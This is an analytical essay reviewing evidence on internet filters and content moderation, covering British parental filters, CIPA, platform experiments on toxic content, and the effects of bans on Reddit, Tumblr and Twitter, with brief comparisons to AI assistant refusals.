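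But the children's ages probably explain much of the gap. Among 11-year-olds, 29% had filters and 7.5% had seen sexual material. Among 16-year-olds, 15% had filters and 35% had seen it. Even useless filters would look effective, because the children who had them tended to be younger. If the age groups were the same size, the published figures imply that age alone would produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, nearly half the gap Przybylski and Nash found. Without those 3 points, the number needed to filter would be nearly 30.

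### The British result

Przybylski and Nash then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their caregivers. They registered their analysis plan before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick the most convenient comparison afterward. Nearly half of the caregivers said they used their broadband or mobile provider's filters.

This time the filters made no visible difference. In the past six months, 178 of 455 teenagers without a filter (39.1%) had seen sexual material, compared with 191 of 485 teenagers with one (39.4%). Violent pornography was the only kind of material with a statistically significant difference. About 14% of teenagers with a filter had seen it, compared with 7% of those without.

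Przybylski and Nash slightly overstated this result when they called it conclusive evidence that filters don't protect young people from sexual material. With this many teenagers, the margin of error runs from about 6 percentage points less exposure to about 6 points more. The survey therefore rules out the 10-point reduction they had set as their minimum, but not a 5-point reduction, which would mean one child protected for every 20 households that use a filter.

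Neither survey can show what effect filters have. Filters are unlikely to lead teenagers to violent pornography, but some parents may install one after discovering what their child has been watching. That would make filters look useless or harmful even if they worked. Filters could also look more effective than they are if the parents who install them supervise their children more closely.

Caregivers are also sometimes wrong about whether they have a filter. In an earlier study of 515 British pairs, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), Przybylski and Nash found that 24% of caregivers didn't know whether they used a home network filter. Sky's new default gave filters to families that had never asked for them. A parent who mistakenly says no puts a filtered child in the unfiltered group, and such errors make any real difference between the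 groups look smaller.

That earlier study also found no benefit from filters, but it had little chance of finding one. Only about ten of the children (2%) had seen something sexual that made them uncomfortable. Website filters aren't designed to prevent several of the other experiences the study covered, such as losing money to a cheat or having a password stolen.

Przybylski and Nash called for a randomized trial. Sky's 2015 campaign would have been a good opportunity for one, because the company was switching on filters for a huge number of homes over about six months and could have chosen the order at random. Researchers could then have compared children in homes that already had filters with children in homes still waiting for them.

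In 2015 about one in ten British 12- to 15-year-olds told Ofcom they knew how to disable a filter, though far fewer admitted to bypassing one. A quarter of parents thought their child could get past the filter on the home connection. *Parents' Survey* (Chestnut, 2025), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, recommends turning filters on but warns parents not to rely on them.

Britain has since put more of the responsibility on the services. Since July 2025 the Online Safety Act has required them to protect children from harmful material, including bullying and hateful posts as well as pornography. Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares surveys from before and after. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing something harmful in the past four weeks was 70% before and 73% after. Fewer said they had come across something inappropriate that upset them,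 down from 29% to 24%. In October Ofcom still saw no significant change in overall exposure after nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). These results are early and depend on children's memories, but moving restrictions from the home to the service hasn't brought a quick improvement.

### What filters block by mistake

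Britain's best-known figure on overblocking isn't very useful because it also counts sites that the filters were right to block. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of 'Porn Filters'* cites a claim by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, that British providers were blocking one in five websites, including political and feminist blogs.

In an American study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2002, Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick (who also studied Slashdot) and colleagues measured how often seven filtering products blocked health sites and pornographic sites. The average rates depended heavily on how strictly they set the filters.

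| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Compared with the loosest setting, the strictest blocked only 4 more of every 100 pornographic sites but about 23 more of every 100 health sites. Even the loosest setting blocked about 10% of the health sites returned by some searches related to sex, such as "condoms". These mistakes hurt some teenagers more than others. Przybylski and Nash cite research suggesting that gay and transgender adolescents rely especially on the internet for information about health and relationships.

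Because most browsing is harmless, even a low error rate can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. If a student opened 990 health pages and 10 pornographic ones, the loosest setting would block about 9 of the pornographic pages and 14 of the health pages. The strictest would still block about 9 pornographic pages, but 238 health pages. Filters would wrongly block a smaller share of pages in ordinary browsing, since health sites contain many of the words that trigger them. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant's refusals, though its error rates may be very different.

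In 2008 the Australian Communications and Media Authority published a laboratory test of six filters designed for internet providers. The filters blocked 88 to 97% of the material they were supposed to block and wrongly blocked 1 to 8% of harmless material, with most under 4%. Both tests are old, so they are a better guide to the trade-off between missing material and overblocking than to the accuracy of today's filters.

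Filters that stop about 90% of pornography in a laboratory can still do little in the surveys, because Przybylski and Nash counted a child as exposed after a single image. If a filter stops 87% of pornographic pages and a child comes across ten in a year, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 25%. About 75% of such children would count as exposed, even though the filter had blocked most of what they would have seen. Any images seen on a friend's phone would raise that share. A filter may therefore be more useful to parents who want their child to see less pornography than to parents who want their child to see none.

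### Filters in American schools and libraries

In American schools and many public libraries, users don't choose the filter. The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which Congress passed in December 2000, requires schools and libraries that accept federal discounts on internet access to block obscene images and child pornography on all their computers. When a minor is using a computer, they must also block images "harmful to minors." The law doesn't require them to block text, but a filter that blocks a whole site blocks its text too.

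A library can avoid the rule by giving up the discount, so the number of filtered libraries is poor evidence of what librarians or readers want. The library gets the discount, but readers are harmed when the filter wrongly blocks a page, such as one about breast cancer.

The American Library Association challenged CIPA in court. A trial court found that popular filters wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of harmless pages, but in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought overblocking was a minor problem because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or turn the filter off. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that readers are unlikely to know what a filter has blocked, so they can't tell whether it's worth asking. An assistant that openly refuses a request avoids part of this problem, because the user knows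 what to look for elsewhere. If it leaves something out of an answer without saying so, the user, like the library reader, is unlikely to know what is missing.

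## Experiments on moderation and participation

Researchers have run experiments on moderation at social networks, often without the platforms' help, whereas Sky never randomized the order in which it switched on its filters. Four studies measured how people's activity changes when a service hides, removes or discourages bad behavior. Their results seem to conflict: moderation reduced the time people spent on Facebook, increased the time some people spent on Twitter, and brought new commenters to a science forum.

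### Hiding toxic posts from readers

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited American adults in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension on their computers. The store listing said that the extension might improve their social media pages and didn't mention toxicity. For two weeks it only recorded what the 742 users did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random, and hid nothing from the other 351.

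Software scored each piece of text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of people who would call it toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, typically in under half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. It hid about 7% of what the platforms sent and cut the average toxicity of what users saw by 73%. The platforms kept sending these users as much toxic material as before.

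People mostly stayed for less time once the toxicity was gone, although that definition of toxicity might suggest they would stay longer. The figures below are from the January 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' May 2026 revision reports effects in the same directions.

| Change caused by hiding toxic posts | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
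| Time spent per day | 1.3 minutes less (9%) | no clear change | 0.6 minutes less (7%) |
| Ads seen per day | 2.3 fewer (27%) | 0.6 fewer (6%), uncertain | not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | 30% lower | 25% lower | no clear change |

The number of ads users saw on Facebook fell by more than the time they spent there, because Facebook puts ads between posts in the feed and users scrolled past about a quarter fewer posts. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, Facebook lost roughly 65 cents per user over the six weeks.

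Much of the lost time went to other social networks. Users spent 1.8 more minutes per day on 38 sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly on social media such as Reddit. This offset about four fifths of the estimated drop on the three treated platforms, which totaled about 2.3 minutes. *Toxic Content and Engagement* (Rizzi and Stalinski, 2025) concludes that regulation pushes users toward less regulated spaces. The experiment fits that view but doesn't establish it, because people who found Facebook duller may have gone to Reddit for any kind of entertainment, not specifically for less regulated content.

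Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe the drop in users' own toxicity as evidence that toxicity is contagious. A simpler mechanism could also contribute, since users can't reply angrily to insults they never see.

The results on time spent are less secure than the table suggests. When the researchers used a more cautious method that accounts for similarity between each person's days, the effect on combined activity across all three platforms was only marginally significant, although the effect on Facebook remained significant. The experiment also had no group with harmless posts hidden at random, so hiding posts of any kind might have made the sites less absorbing. The mix of topics hardly changed, which rules out a shift in topics as the explanation. Users who had been seeing the most toxic material reacted most strongly, but they also had the most posts hidden.

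The extension didn't work on phones, so users could have moved their browsing there. But on Twitter, where the researchers could check, users also posted less from their phones.

### Reporting hateful tweets

Jiménez-Durán had already tested what happens when a platform acts against the person who posts. Over two months he collected 6,000 tweets, each from a different user. Nearly all of the tweets contained slurs about disability. The day after each tweet appeared, he randomly either reported it to Twitter or left it alone.

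Reporting a tweet raised the chance that Twitter would remove it within three weeks by 66%, or 1.4 percentage points, which implies an increase from about 2.1% to 3.5%. In another 6.6% of the reported cases, Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that it had found a violation, but he could see no penalty. Twitter had probably locked some of those accounts temporarily.

The people who had posted the slurs behaved much as before. Their time on Twitter, which Jiménez-Durán estimated from their tweets and likes, rose by 7.5%, and the hateful share of their tweets fell by 1.8%. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

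Most of the tweets were replies, and the people they replied to became more active. Over the three weeks, those people spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or 10 minutes a week. The increase was about 13% when human readers judged the tweet to be an attack rather than something else, such as banter between friends. ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022) puts the increase for attacked users at 13 minutes a week.

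The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size is hard to believe. The 10 minutes are an average over everyone in the reported group, including the majority whose attacker received no known penalty. Reporting led to an extra removal or a hidden penalty in about 8% of cases. If those cases produced the whole effect, each target in them must have more than doubled their time on Twitter, adding about two hours a week. Twitter may have acted more often than it told Jiménez-Durán, as he suspects. If it didn't, some of the 10% is probably due to chance.

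### Comments on either side of a threshold

A company can't easily run an experiment that randomly leaves threats of violence online. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead relies on how Facebook's software makes decisions. It uses 412 million public comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022.

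Facebook's software gives each comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from people unless they change a setting to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author.

Suppose the threshold for deletion is 0.90. Comments that score 0.899 and 0.901 are practically the same, and the people who wrote them are probably similar too, but Facebook usually deletes the second and only hides the first. If people whose comments score just above the threshold later behave differently from those whose comments score just below it, deletion is very likely the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

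The threshold isn't perfectly sharp, because users can report a lower-scoring comment and get it deleted, and other systems sometimes spare a higher-scoring one. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this with a division:

effect of deletion = jump in later behavior ÷ jump in the probability of deletion.

For example, if crossing the threshold raised the probability of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowered later violations by 0.06 per person, each deletion would have prevented 0.12 violations.

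In the week after a deletion, people with no recent violations posted about 4.6 fewer comments than the 13 posted by similar people just below the threshold, a drop of about 35%. Facebook later hid or deleted 0.12 fewer of their comments, a drop of about half from an average of 0.23. Because this second drop was proportionally larger, they were also breaking the rules less often per comment.

Over four weeks, the estimated loss was 2 comments, while the reduction in violations had grown to 0.19. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion discouraged rule-breaking for longer than it discouraged commenting. They may be right, but the margin of error on the comment estimate runs from 10 fewer to 6 more, so a lasting loss of activity is still quite possible.

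In threads that had no more than 20 comments at the time, deletion also reduced later comments by about 13, from an average of 28 just below the threshold, and later violations by 0.9, from an average of 1.5. It made no clear difference in longer threads. In the shorter threads, other participants posted less and broke fewer rules, even though Facebook had not sanctioned them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that deletion keeps a conversation from derailing. Perhaps the person whose comment was deleted also stopped arguing after the warning, leaving the others with nobody to argue with.

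Hiding a comment had no clear effect on anyone's later behavior. This could be because the author got no warning, or because the comments near the lower threshold were milder. The method measures effects only close to each threshold, so it can't show how people respond when Facebook deletes an obvious threat. At the upper threshold, it compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook was already hiding the comments just below it.

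### Showing newcomers the rules

The studies above tested the effects of hiding or removing material. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (J. Nathan Matias, 2019) tested whether stating the rules in advance affects who takes part. Matias worked with Reddit's science forum, which had about 13 million subscribers. A random selection of the discussions began with an announcement of the forum's rules, and the rest had none.

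The announcement increased newcomers' participation by about 70% on average and raised the share of their comments that followed the rules by more than 8 percentage points. The rise in participation suggests that strict rules do not mainly scare people away.

This is the best experimental support for the moderation claim, because it concerns people deciding whether to join in. But the forum's moderators enforced the same rules in both groups of discussions, so the experiment shows the benefit of telling people about the rules, not whether stricter rules would have attracted more people. First-time commenters may also have been reading the forum for years, so their comments don't necessarily mean that Reddit gained users.

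### Whose activity, and for how long

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the results are sorted by whose activity each researcher counted.

| Whose activity | What happened to them | Change in activity | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook readers | An extension hid toxic posts | 9% less time | Six weeks |
| People who received hateful replies on Twitter | Jiménez-Durán reported the reply | About 10% more time | Three weeks |
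| Authors of hateful tweets | Jiménez-Durán reported them | No clear change | Three weeks |
| Facebook commenters with no recent violations | Facebook deleted a comment | About 35% fewer comments | One week |
| The same kind of commenter | Facebook deleted a comment | No clear change | Four weeks |
| Newcomers to a science forum | They saw the rules | About 70% more participation | Individual discussions |

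An insult can drive away its target while entertaining everyone else. Since a post can have one target and thousands of readers, a platform that counted only total minutes might prefer to leave the insult up. The average Facebook reader in the extension experiment spent about 9 fewer minutes a week on the site, nearly as much as the average target on Twitter gained, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The extension hid 7% of everything a reader would have seen, whereas removing one tweet hardly changes anyone's feed.

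The two findings on authors are also more compatible than they seem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated how deletion affects people whose comments Facebook deletes. Jiménez-Durán averaged over everyone he reported, and Twitter ignored most of the reports. If a sanction cut a person's activity by 35% and reporting led to a sanction in 8% of cases, the average drop would be about 3%. His experiment was too small to detect a drop that small, so it can't show that sanctions leave people's activity unchanged.

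Commenters whose comments Facebook deleted are the closest parallel in the table to users whom a private AI assistant refuses. The match is imperfect because Facebook warned these commenters that they had broken a rule, while an assistant may refuse someone who has done nothing wrong.

### Engagement and welfare

Platforms track *engagement*, which includes the time people spend, the posts they read and the ads they click. Engagement is an imperfect measure of *welfare*, meaning how well off people are, although people usually spend more time on things they like. If someone hates coming across vicious posts but can't resist reading the replies, more such posts would raise that person's engagement and lower their welfare.

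Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this possibility in a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans. They said they were hiring someone to transcribe 100 social media posts, and gave each participant two for practice. In the second post, one group read the words "I hate Mondays", and another read the same post with a racial group in place of Mondays. A third group read "You are very misguided", and a fourth read an obscene insult with much the same meaning. Below the post was a link to three comments, which participants could open for no extra pay.

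Overall, about 34% of people opened the comments, and the toxic versions raised the share by 6 percentage points. The racist post raised it by 9 points and the obscene insult by 3, though the 3-point increase could be due to chance.

Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept for the full job. The lowest bidder would get the work at the second-lowest bid, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. People who had seen the racist post asked for 62 cents more, on an average bid of about $13.60. The obscene insult did not change the bids. People also found the racist post less entertaining than the one about Mondays, but they found the obscene insult more entertaining than its polite version.

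People weren't willing to read more toxic posts for less money, as they should have been if they had opened the comments because they enjoyed such posts. But the evidence that the racist post made them worse off is weak, because the 62-cent difference is no longer statistically significant without the pilot study's participants. The abstract of the 2026 revision mentions curiosity but not welfare.

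To study how moderation affects users' welfare, Jiménez-Durán asked 3,000 American Twitter users how much they would have to be paid to give up social media for a week. He first told half of them that Twitter acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other half that it acted on 9.1%. Both figures were true, under different definitions of "hateful". The two groups asked for almost exactly the same amount, about $34. Existing users therefore don't seem to value social media much more when they think moderation is slightly stricter. The survey could have missed a difference of a few dollars, though, and even at the higher rate Twitter left most hateful tweets alone.

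A newer experiment, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), followed 664 people who used an extension on Facebook, X and Reddit. After six weeks without most toxic posts, people had worse symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group, by about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. These results complicate the idea that toxic posts keep people online while making them miserable.

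Unlike the earlier experiment, this one hid a similar number of posts at random from some participants, and their mental health didn't change. Those who lost toxic posts also became lonelier. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. The researchers think the hidden posts had kept users in touch with what their friends and political allies were arguing about.

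That could explain why the survey suggested the opposite. Its participants judged posts by anonymous strangers, whereas an unpleasant post on Facebook may come from a relative. The finding still needs to be replicated. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, people who quit Facebook entirely for four weeks felt slightly better. It would be surprising, though not impossible, if losing only the nastiest posts harmed people more than losing all posts helped them.

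The moderation claim is about whether people join a service and stay, which is different from both engagement and welfare. Someone who spends 13 minutes a day on Facebook instead of 14 is still a user, even if Facebook loses some advertising revenue.

### Who would join a cleaner service

All 742 people in the extension experiment already used social media. The sample therefore excluded anyone who had left or never joined because of the abuse, and those are the people stricter moderation might attract. The experiment measured only any loss from stricter moderation among people who had tolerated the existing level.

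Suppose a service has 1,000 users who each spend 14.3 minutes a day on it, the Facebook average in the experiment. If moderation cuts each user's time by 1.3 minutes a day, the service loses 1,300 minutes a day. It would need 100 new users at 13 minutes each to make up the loss. Hiding posts for six weeks can't show how many people would join.

The extension also changed the service only for individual participants, so the experiment couldn't detect network effects. If a platform cleaned up everyone's feed, some people might post more because they no longer feared abuse, and others might join because their friends had. The service might also become known as pleasant, which couldn't happen in the experiment because participants didn't know their feeds were cleaner.

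Six weeks may be too short even for existing users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, describes a separate experiment that replaced Facebook's personally targeted ads with ads meant for other people. After six weeks, the change had no clear effect on time spent on Facebook. Over 19 weeks, it reduced that time by 13%, although this result too weakens under the more cautious method. People may need months to notice that a service has improved or worsened and change their habits. The effect of hiding toxic posts could therefore grow with time, or fade as people find other things to read.

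A proper test would randomly assign different rules to whole communities and count who joined and who was still there a year later. Matias came closest, because everyone in a discussion saw the same announcement, but he studied individual discussions rather than membership over a year. Platforms could run the longer test themselves. Without such a test, the evidence on joining comes mostly from sudden policy changes. ProMarket reports that new sign-ups at Gab soared around the time larger platforms suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. In 2022, some Twitter users who expected Elon Musk to relax the site's rules moved to Mastodon, which had a reputation for being safer.

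## What users do when a platform bans content

A platform's logs show which users stayed after a ban but not where the others went, so to measure displacement, researchers have to identify the same people on another platform.

### Following people across a ban

Researchers usually track users after a ban by matching usernames across sites. When Reddit banned some well-known communities, many of their members rebuilt them on Voat, a similar site, and kept their usernames. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset on bans, pairs these users' posts in a banned community with their later posts on Voat. It leaves out people who read without posting, as well as people who changed usernames, who are hard to tell apart from those who quit.

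Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the ban, because people drift away from forums all the time. They can estimate this from a comparison group of similar users whom the ban did not affect:

effect of the ban = change among affected users − change among comparison users.

If 16% of the affected users and 2% of the comparison users stop posting, the estimated effect of the ban is the difference, 14 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe whether they would have, but the assumption is more believable if the groups were changing in parallel before the ban.

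### Two communities that built their own sites

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. Reddit banned Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of The_Donald from posting in February 2020. The_Donald's moderators had built a backup site in 2019 and advertised it on Reddit, and members could reserve their old usernames there.

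The researchers fitted one trend line to the 120 days before each move and another to the 120 days after, leaving out the 15 days on either side of it. The gap between the two lines on the date of the move measures the sudden change in activity.

| Daily activity on the date of the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting | 7,593 → 2,819 (down 63%) | 960 → 183 (down 81%) |
| Posts | 26,650 → 12,234 (down 54%) | 4,840 → 2,189 (down 55%) |
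| Newcomers | 215 → 137 (down 36%) | 225 → 10 (down 96%) |

The paper reports some drops of more than 100% for Incels because it divides each drop by the average for the previous four months, when the community was smaller. The percentages in the table compare the two trend lines instead.

The drops are steep, but the people who moved posted a lot. The_Donald's members posted about 2.7 million times on the new site over the full 120 days, only 10% less than in their last 120 days on Reddit. Incels members posted 15% more than before, although the number of people posting fell from 18,088 to 2,270. The total number of posts barely fell, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the moves significantly reduced posting, which is right if one assumes that Incels would have kept growing at its earlier rate.

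Individuals didn't post more after the move, however; the communities had mainly lost their casual members. Members whose usernames appeared on both sites had already posted more than three times as much as the average member of The_Donald, and 16 times as much as the average member of Incels. After the move, their posting typically fell by about 43% and 31%, respectively.

Some of those who moved also became more hostile. Among The_Donald's matched members, the share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by about 32%. The rise among Incels members was about 10% and could be due to chance. Both figures include only members who wrote at least one toxic post on each site. The study had no comparison group, so anger over events in 2020 may have contributed to the rise among Trump's supporters. The researchers still found similar changes across the whole community when they excluded the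 weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, but they couldn't exclude the effects of the pandemic, which took hold in the United States within weeks of the move.

If The_Donald's members wrote 10% fewer posts and each post was 32% more likely to be toxic, they wrote nearly a fifth more toxic posts than before. This estimate is rough because the matched members may not be typical. Reddit's other users still benefited because the posts were now on a site they had no reason to visit.

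### Reddit's mass ban of 2020

On June 29, 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 communities, mostly for hateful content. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,540 regular members of 15 of the most popular banned communities through their comments elsewhere on Reddit. Over the next seven months, 15.6% posted nothing. Those who stayed reduced the toxicity of their comments by 6.6% on average.

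That study had no comparison group. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) added one in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, using 16,937 people from three huge forums for politics, world news and general questions. Only 1.8% of them stopped posting, so the ban probably caused most of the departures. However, members who opened new accounts would count as having left, so the true number of departures could be lower.

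The comparison group matters even more for the number of comments. After the ban, the affected members wrote 32% fewer comments in the rest of Reddit, but the comparison group also wrote 28% fewer. Most of the drop was therefore probably not a protest, since people chosen for having been active tend to become less active whatever the platform does. The affected members had also written 2.2 million comments inside the banned communities, and they didn't replace these with comments elsewhere on Reddit.

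The newer study also estimates a smaller reduction in toxicity, 4.1% instead of the earlier 6.6%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average for members who stayed fell from 0.147 to 0.141. The comparison group's average hardly changed, so most of the difference between the two estimates presumably comes from using averages instead of medians. Few readers would notice a reduction of either size.

Some users reacted very differently from the average. About 5% of those who stayed raised their toxicity score by more than 0.1, or roughly 70% of the average level before the ban. Changes this large were much rarer in the comparison group. Most of this 5% didn't post more than before, and other users seldom upvoted them.

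After Reddit banned two forums in the "manosphere", a group of anti-feminist movements that includes the incels, more newcomers came to a Reddit forum for people trying to leave it. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that the number of newcomers rose by 174% after the ban on Braincels, a successor to the Incels forum, and by 32% after the ban on a forum for men who avoid women. These percentages may be large because the forum was small, and some newcomers may have come to argue. Still, researchers who look for displaced users only on more extreme sites will miss those who turn to forums like this one.

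The bans did Reddit no obvious lasting damage. It had more than 130 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit’s user base grows to more than 130 million daily actives*). The growth came years after the bans and had many possible causes, so it is weak evidence of whether they attracted anyone.

### Tumblr bans adult content

Reddit's bans mostly targeted hateful communities. Tumblr, a blogging site whose users were mainly young women, banned pornography, which was lawful and which many of them liked. *Pornography consumption in Social Media* (Coletto, Aiello and colleagues, 2016) found that fewer than 1% of Tumblr's users posted original pornography, but 22% liked it, shared it or followed somebody who posted it. For some of that 22%, it was probably a minor part of what they saw.

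Tumblr's founder, David Karp, had once called it "an excellent platform for porn", according to The Conversation. Then Verizon took over, Karp left, and a new federal law made websites liable for sex trafficking on their pages. In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store because of child sexual abuse images. Two weeks later, Tumblr announced that it would ban adult content from December 17 (Stampler, 2018, *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy*), though written erotica could stay.

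Statista reports that a Tumblr spokesperson later defended the ban as preparing the business for "long-term growth among more types of users". This is nearly the same as the original moderation claim, but the early traffic figures did not support it. PinkNews' *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) reports that visits fell 29% in two months, from 521 million in December 2018 to 437 million in January and 370 million in February.

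The 29% drop exaggerates the effect of the ban. February has three fewer days than December, and visits per day fell by only 21%. Traffic was also shrinking before the ban. Techweez (2019) gives 642 million visits for February 2018, which implies that daily visits had been falling by about 3% a month. If that decline had continued, Tumblr would have had about 15.8 million visits a day in February 2019. It had 13.2 million, which suggests that the ban reduced visits by about 16% in the first two months. This estimate is rough because it rests on very few months, and because December's traffic already included two weeks under the ban.

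Tumblr enforced the ban with software that made obvious mistakes. The artist Vitrove posted a photo of a spool of thread four times, and the software flagged it as sensitive each time, according to Business Insider India's *A year after Tumblr's porn ban, some users are still struggling* (2019). So the fall in traffic may include people who never wanted pornography but lost harmless posts. EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* criticizes both the software and the loss of communities that marginalized people had built there.

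In 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr to Automattic for less than $3 million. Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013. The loss of value began before the ban, so the ban can't have started it, though Vice connects the low price to the ban. Fortune (2019) calls the ban "the last straw" and says that young users had been leaving for years.

Tumblr partly reversed its ban in November 2022, allowing nudity again but not explicit sex. It had recently added labels that let users hide, blur or show adult posts, as Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, explained on his blog, ma.tt. In principle, these user-controlled filters could have replaced much of the original ban. Mullenweg said Tumblr didn't go further because payment processors and app stores dislike pornography, according to Paper. By then, people who had left in 2018 had had four years to settle elsewhere, so traffic after the reversal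 would be a poor guide to how many would have stayed without the ban.

### Fan fiction builds its own archive

Fan-fiction writers had dealt with bans long before Tumblr's. FanFiction.net, a large public archive, stopped accepting its most explicit category of stories in 2002. In May 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended about 500 accounts after campaigners complained about material on child abuse. The suspensions also hit fan-fiction communities and support groups for abuse survivors. LiveJournal apologized and restored many accounts, but some fans no longer trusted it.

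Fans then built a nonprofit site, Archive of Our Own, which opened to the public in November 2009. It accepts explicit stories and asks writers to label them, so readers can avoid what they don't want. LiveJournal's suspensions were only part of the reason for building it. A fan had proposed such an archive earlier in the month of the suspensions, when many fans were angry about a company that hoped to profit from their stories.

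Archive of Our Own made later bans easier to escape. Writers who lost their explicit stories on FanFiction.net in 2002 had few good places to take them. When the site removed another large batch in 2012, the archive already existed, and so many people wanted accounts that it had a long waiting list.

Casey Fiesler and Brianna Dym studied these moves in *Moving Across Lands* (2020), using 28 interviews and 1,886 survey responses from fans. Policy changes were one cause of migration, along with problems with a site's design and changes in the community. When fans moved, groups of friends broke up and stories disappeared. The survey reached people who were still fans, so it probably missed many who had quit during a move.

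Archive of Our Own stores stories well but has never been much of a place to chat, so many fans talked on Tumblr and put their fiction in the archive. The two services had different rules, and when Tumblr banned adult images in 2018, the fiction was already in the archive. Fans were too few to explain much of Tumblr's lost traffic. The Mary Sue's *Tumblr traffic decline since adult NFSW ban* describes them as noisy but a small fraction of its visitors.

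### Leaving Twitter after the rules loosened

People also leave when a platform removes too little. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, relaxed its moderation and renamed it X. Many unhappy users tried Bluesky, an independent service that resembles the old Twitter, especially after the American election of November 2024. Others went to Meta's Threads.

Bluesky gained many accounts but didn't keep most of the people who tried it. Its app's average monthly users, not counting people who use the website, fell 52%, from 22.1 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Lagidze, *Bluesky lost half its active users*, 2026). By October it had 46 million registered accounts but only about 3 million daily users (KampaignLab, *Bluesky, Threads, and the Open Social Web*, 2026). In one week of November, 138,076 people opened accounts, 2.74 million accounts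 were active and 1.29 million posted (bskycheck, *Bluesky this week*, 2026).

Threads has done far better than Bluesky, with more than 147 million daily users, as Rojas (2026) reported in *A decentralized rival gained 10 million users in two months*. KampaignLab puts it ahead of X in daily use on phones. Its lead over Bluesky probably has more to do with Instagram than with a preference for stricter moderation. Instagram users could join Threads with an existing account and follow many of the same people right away, which Bluesky couldn't offer. Threads also kept growing after Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025.

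Not everyone who left Twitter did so because of its rules. Many disliked Musk or his politics and might have left even if he had kept every moderator. The political scientist David Karpf joked that Musk's personality had overcome 17 years of network effects. But in *Bluesky is a record store* (Karpf, 2026), he called the migration incomplete and cited another writer's complaint that politicians and media institutions had stayed on X.

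By the fall of 2026, some well-known technology writers had gone back to X. *Why does this chart just go down?* (Birchler, 2026) quotes M. G. Siegler, who thought two of them would have preferred to stay away but needed X for their businesses. Siegler didn't see a real surge in usage. Those writers returned for an audience, which Bluesky's stricter moderation couldn't replace.

Lagidze suggests that Bluesky also declined because its users seldom disagree with one another. That fits the experiment in which people spent less time on Facebook after an extension hid toxic posts. The explanation is only a guess, though, since most new services lose many of the people who join in a rush.

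### What decides whether people leave

People probably leave a platform when it bans most of what they came for. The studies of Reddit can't fully test this because they followed only people who also commented elsewhere on the site, which excluded 288 regular members who had posted only in the banned communities. Counting all 288 as having left would raise the share who left from 15.6% to 17%.

Among the rest, how much a person posted in a banned community is a surprisingly poor predictor of what they do after the ban. The table covers the five communities with more than 1,000 regular members in the data from Cima and colleagues. The middle column shows the share of those members' Reddit comments posted in the banned community.

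| Banned community | Share of comments written there | Share of members who left Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| ChapoTrapHouse | 26% | 10% |
| The_Donald | 19% | 24% |
| GenderCritical | 16% | 32% |
| ConsumeProduct | 5% | 26% |
| DarkHumorAndMemes | 3% | 14% |

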